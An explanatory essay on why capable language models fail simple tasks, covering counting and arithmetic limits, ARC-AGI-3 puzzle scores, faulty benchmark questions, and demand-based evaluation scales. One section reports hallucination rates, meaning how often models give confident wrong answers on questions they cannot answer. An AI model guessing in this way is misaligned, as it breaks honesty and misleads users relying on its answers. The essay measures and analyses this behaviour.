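Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They removed or corrected faulty questions in samples from 15 older, easy benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, at its highest effort setting, then made no mistakes on ten of them. On the 14 text benchmarks, it made 13 mistakes in 2,752 questions. This is a big change from 2023. o1 also made no mistakes on 150 one-step arithmetic problems, but by the rule of three, its true error rate on such problems could still be as high as 2%.

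In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) avoided the sampling problem by testing every case up to a given size. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which a model gets every case right. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, it was right for every string of up to four digits but wrong for 11000.

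In these tests, GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately, without writing out steps or using a calculator. Sato also found that the reasoning version often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced. A recent model can therefore be free of errors up to 126 × 126 in one task but only up to four digits in another, and few users would guess these limits. The limits can also depend on the prompt's wording. A small Qwen model was right up to 15 × 15 with one prompt, but made a mistake at size 13 with another.

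In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. The models were nearly always correct up to some length, then quickly lost the ability to count exactly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of 2026's strongest models, had a limit of 317. Separating the items with a section sign instead of a comma lowered another leading model's limit from 89 to 19.

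Reasoning didn't generally help with counting. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as much text. A person with a pencil could keep counting indefinitely, and so could a model allowed to run a one-line program.

In more practical work, models can still make frequent errors on easy tasks. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can turn programming problems into precise formal specifications. The best model succeeded on 90% of the easiest problems and 50% of a much harder group. Difficulty predicted its success quite well, but someone who needed correct specifications would have to check even the easy ones.

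### Games that people could solve and AI could not

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI systems, released a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows a coloured grid and offers a few actions. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

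People could solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one finished every level. A game that eight of the ten failed could therefore count as solvable, though six or more people solved many of the games.

The scoring is also strict. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model took, then squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Still, 0.5% is extremely low, because playing just one of the leaderboard's 55 games as efficiently as a good human player would have earned 1.8%.

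Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard setup by November. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with an eighth more actions than the human benchmark would also get 79%, so that score doesn't have to mean failing a fifth of the games.

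A model's score can depend heavily on the software supporting it. In the foundation's early tests, software that researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard score is therefore better evidence of how a model will handle an unfamiliar game without help.

Over the same months, models produced new mathematics. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) describes a trial in which a partly autonomous system based on Google's Gemini worked through 700 mathematical problems listed as open. The system found apparently new solutions to five and existing solutions to eight more. By September, models had scored 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves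 that had been open since 1991, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

In the spring of 2026, models that could do very advanced mathematics couldn't play games that many untrained people finished in minutes. Eight months later, most of that gap had closed. Scores on the previous version of the test had risen in a similar way. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test in November 2026.

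Progress on other puzzles was just as fast. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, three leading models solved none of 200 Snowflake puzzles, a sudoku variant. By October, newer models almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, though these puzzles came from a different version of the generator.

These results show that a strong model can fail at something people find easy, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens, because the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A random sample of tasks that people find easy would presumably show a much smaller gap.

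### Guessing at unknown facts

A model can also be excellent at reasoning but bad at admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions from many fields, which the model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

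In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

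The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong, as earlier results in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) show. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would give 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones. Haiku would give 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, and decline the other 62. The two models were right about equally often when they answered (44% and 42% of the time), but GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers because it declined far fewer questions.

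Reasoning tests usually score both a wrong answer and a blank as zero, so guessing carries no penalty. A perfect score also leaves no wrong answers to examine. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show how the model will respond when a user asks a factual question it can't answer.

### Why strong models fail easy tasks

Some of these tasks are easy only for people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a large study of an earlier ARC test in which difficulty for people did not correlate with difficulty for AI. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was nearly perfect at a 31-move version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. The number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty for that model, perhaps because the Tower of Hanoi was more common in its training data. But a poor measure of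 difficulty can't explain the failures that Yang and colleagues found, because their hard questions include everything the easy ones require.

Many of those failures look like carelessness. In one problem, GPT-4 worked out that it needed the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, then used Thursday's figure. Dai and Fan found that in 284 of 296 measurements, a model's first wrong count was an isolated slip, and the model went on to count longer strings correctly. The badly chosen output limit in Epoch's tests may also have been a slip.

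Slips add up in long tasks, as in the earlier example of a drive made up of ten easy tasks. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models did worse at counting words, checking logic and planning trips as the tasks got longer, even though each step stayed simple. Repeating a task and taking the most common answer can remove many slips, as long as they are independent.

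Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't help much if it lacks the skill to answer. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested named the first event more than 85% of the time. Taking the most common answer would make those models wrong even more consistently. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that models do badly at programming in obscure languages, and argues that difficulty alone can't be the reason, since models do well at olympiad mathematics. It also cites the 700 open problems as support, which is less convincing because the system addressed fewer than 2% of them.

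A system can also be uneven within a single skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained small neural networks on a task that depends on five intermediate sums. The networks learned to compute the sums unevenly, which explained some of their failures on the full task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similarly uneven at division. In a problem about seating 4,422 students on six-seat buses, it correctly got 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was prime, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

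Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the test is faulty. One question that Vendrow and colleagues removed mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". Faulty questions accounted for 77% of models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, and 48% on GSM8K. On a test of what pronouns refer to, they accounted for only 10%, and several models really did fail to work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen, it is the coffee that fills with ink.

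Developers may also train models on material that resembles the hard test and neglect easier material. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models physics problems from prize-winning students' practice materials. Four leading models scored more than 10 points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones, while human contestants did worse as difficulty rose. Xu and colleagues think developers had trained the models on competition problems, which resemble the hard group more than the medium one. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with and without such problems.

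There is more direct evidence that Gemini 3 was familiar with the earlier ARC tests. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and the model used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't explained the code. The foundation takes this as a sign that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. If developers later trained on similar games, some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to other unfamiliar tasks.

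### Predicting success from a task's demands

To anticipate these failures, an evaluator needs more than one difficulty score for each task. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known maths competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems it will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues try to address this by rating tasks on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive abilities, five are branches of knowledge, and two are how unusual a task is and how much of it there is.

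Each demand has a scale from 0 (not required) to 5 or more. The scoring guide describes every level and gives three examples. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple additions need no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they rate higher for volume because there are more chances to make a mistake. A separate scale records how hard the answer is to guess, since a weak model can look able by guessing correctly on a multiple-choice question.

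Evaluators profile a model by running it on the rated questions and plotting its success rate against the level of each of the 18 demands. Each curve gives an estimate of one ability. In tests of 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved logic, maths and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. Two models with the same average could therefore have different profiles.

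Evaluators can then compare a new task's demands with the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that a program trained on the ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than programs that used the questions' text. A buyer's tasks are usually unfamiliar too. But this result shows only that the ratings are more useful than the text, and the program can still be wrong about a particular question.

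A profile can't predict which attempt will contain a careless slip. It can also miss a weakness that none of the scales describes. Counting 400 identical items would probably rate low for reasoning and knowledge, so the volume rating would be the only hint that most models will fail. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, keeps 16 of the demands and leaves out volume and unusualness. Those may be the two most useful demands for finding easy tasks that a strong model will fail.
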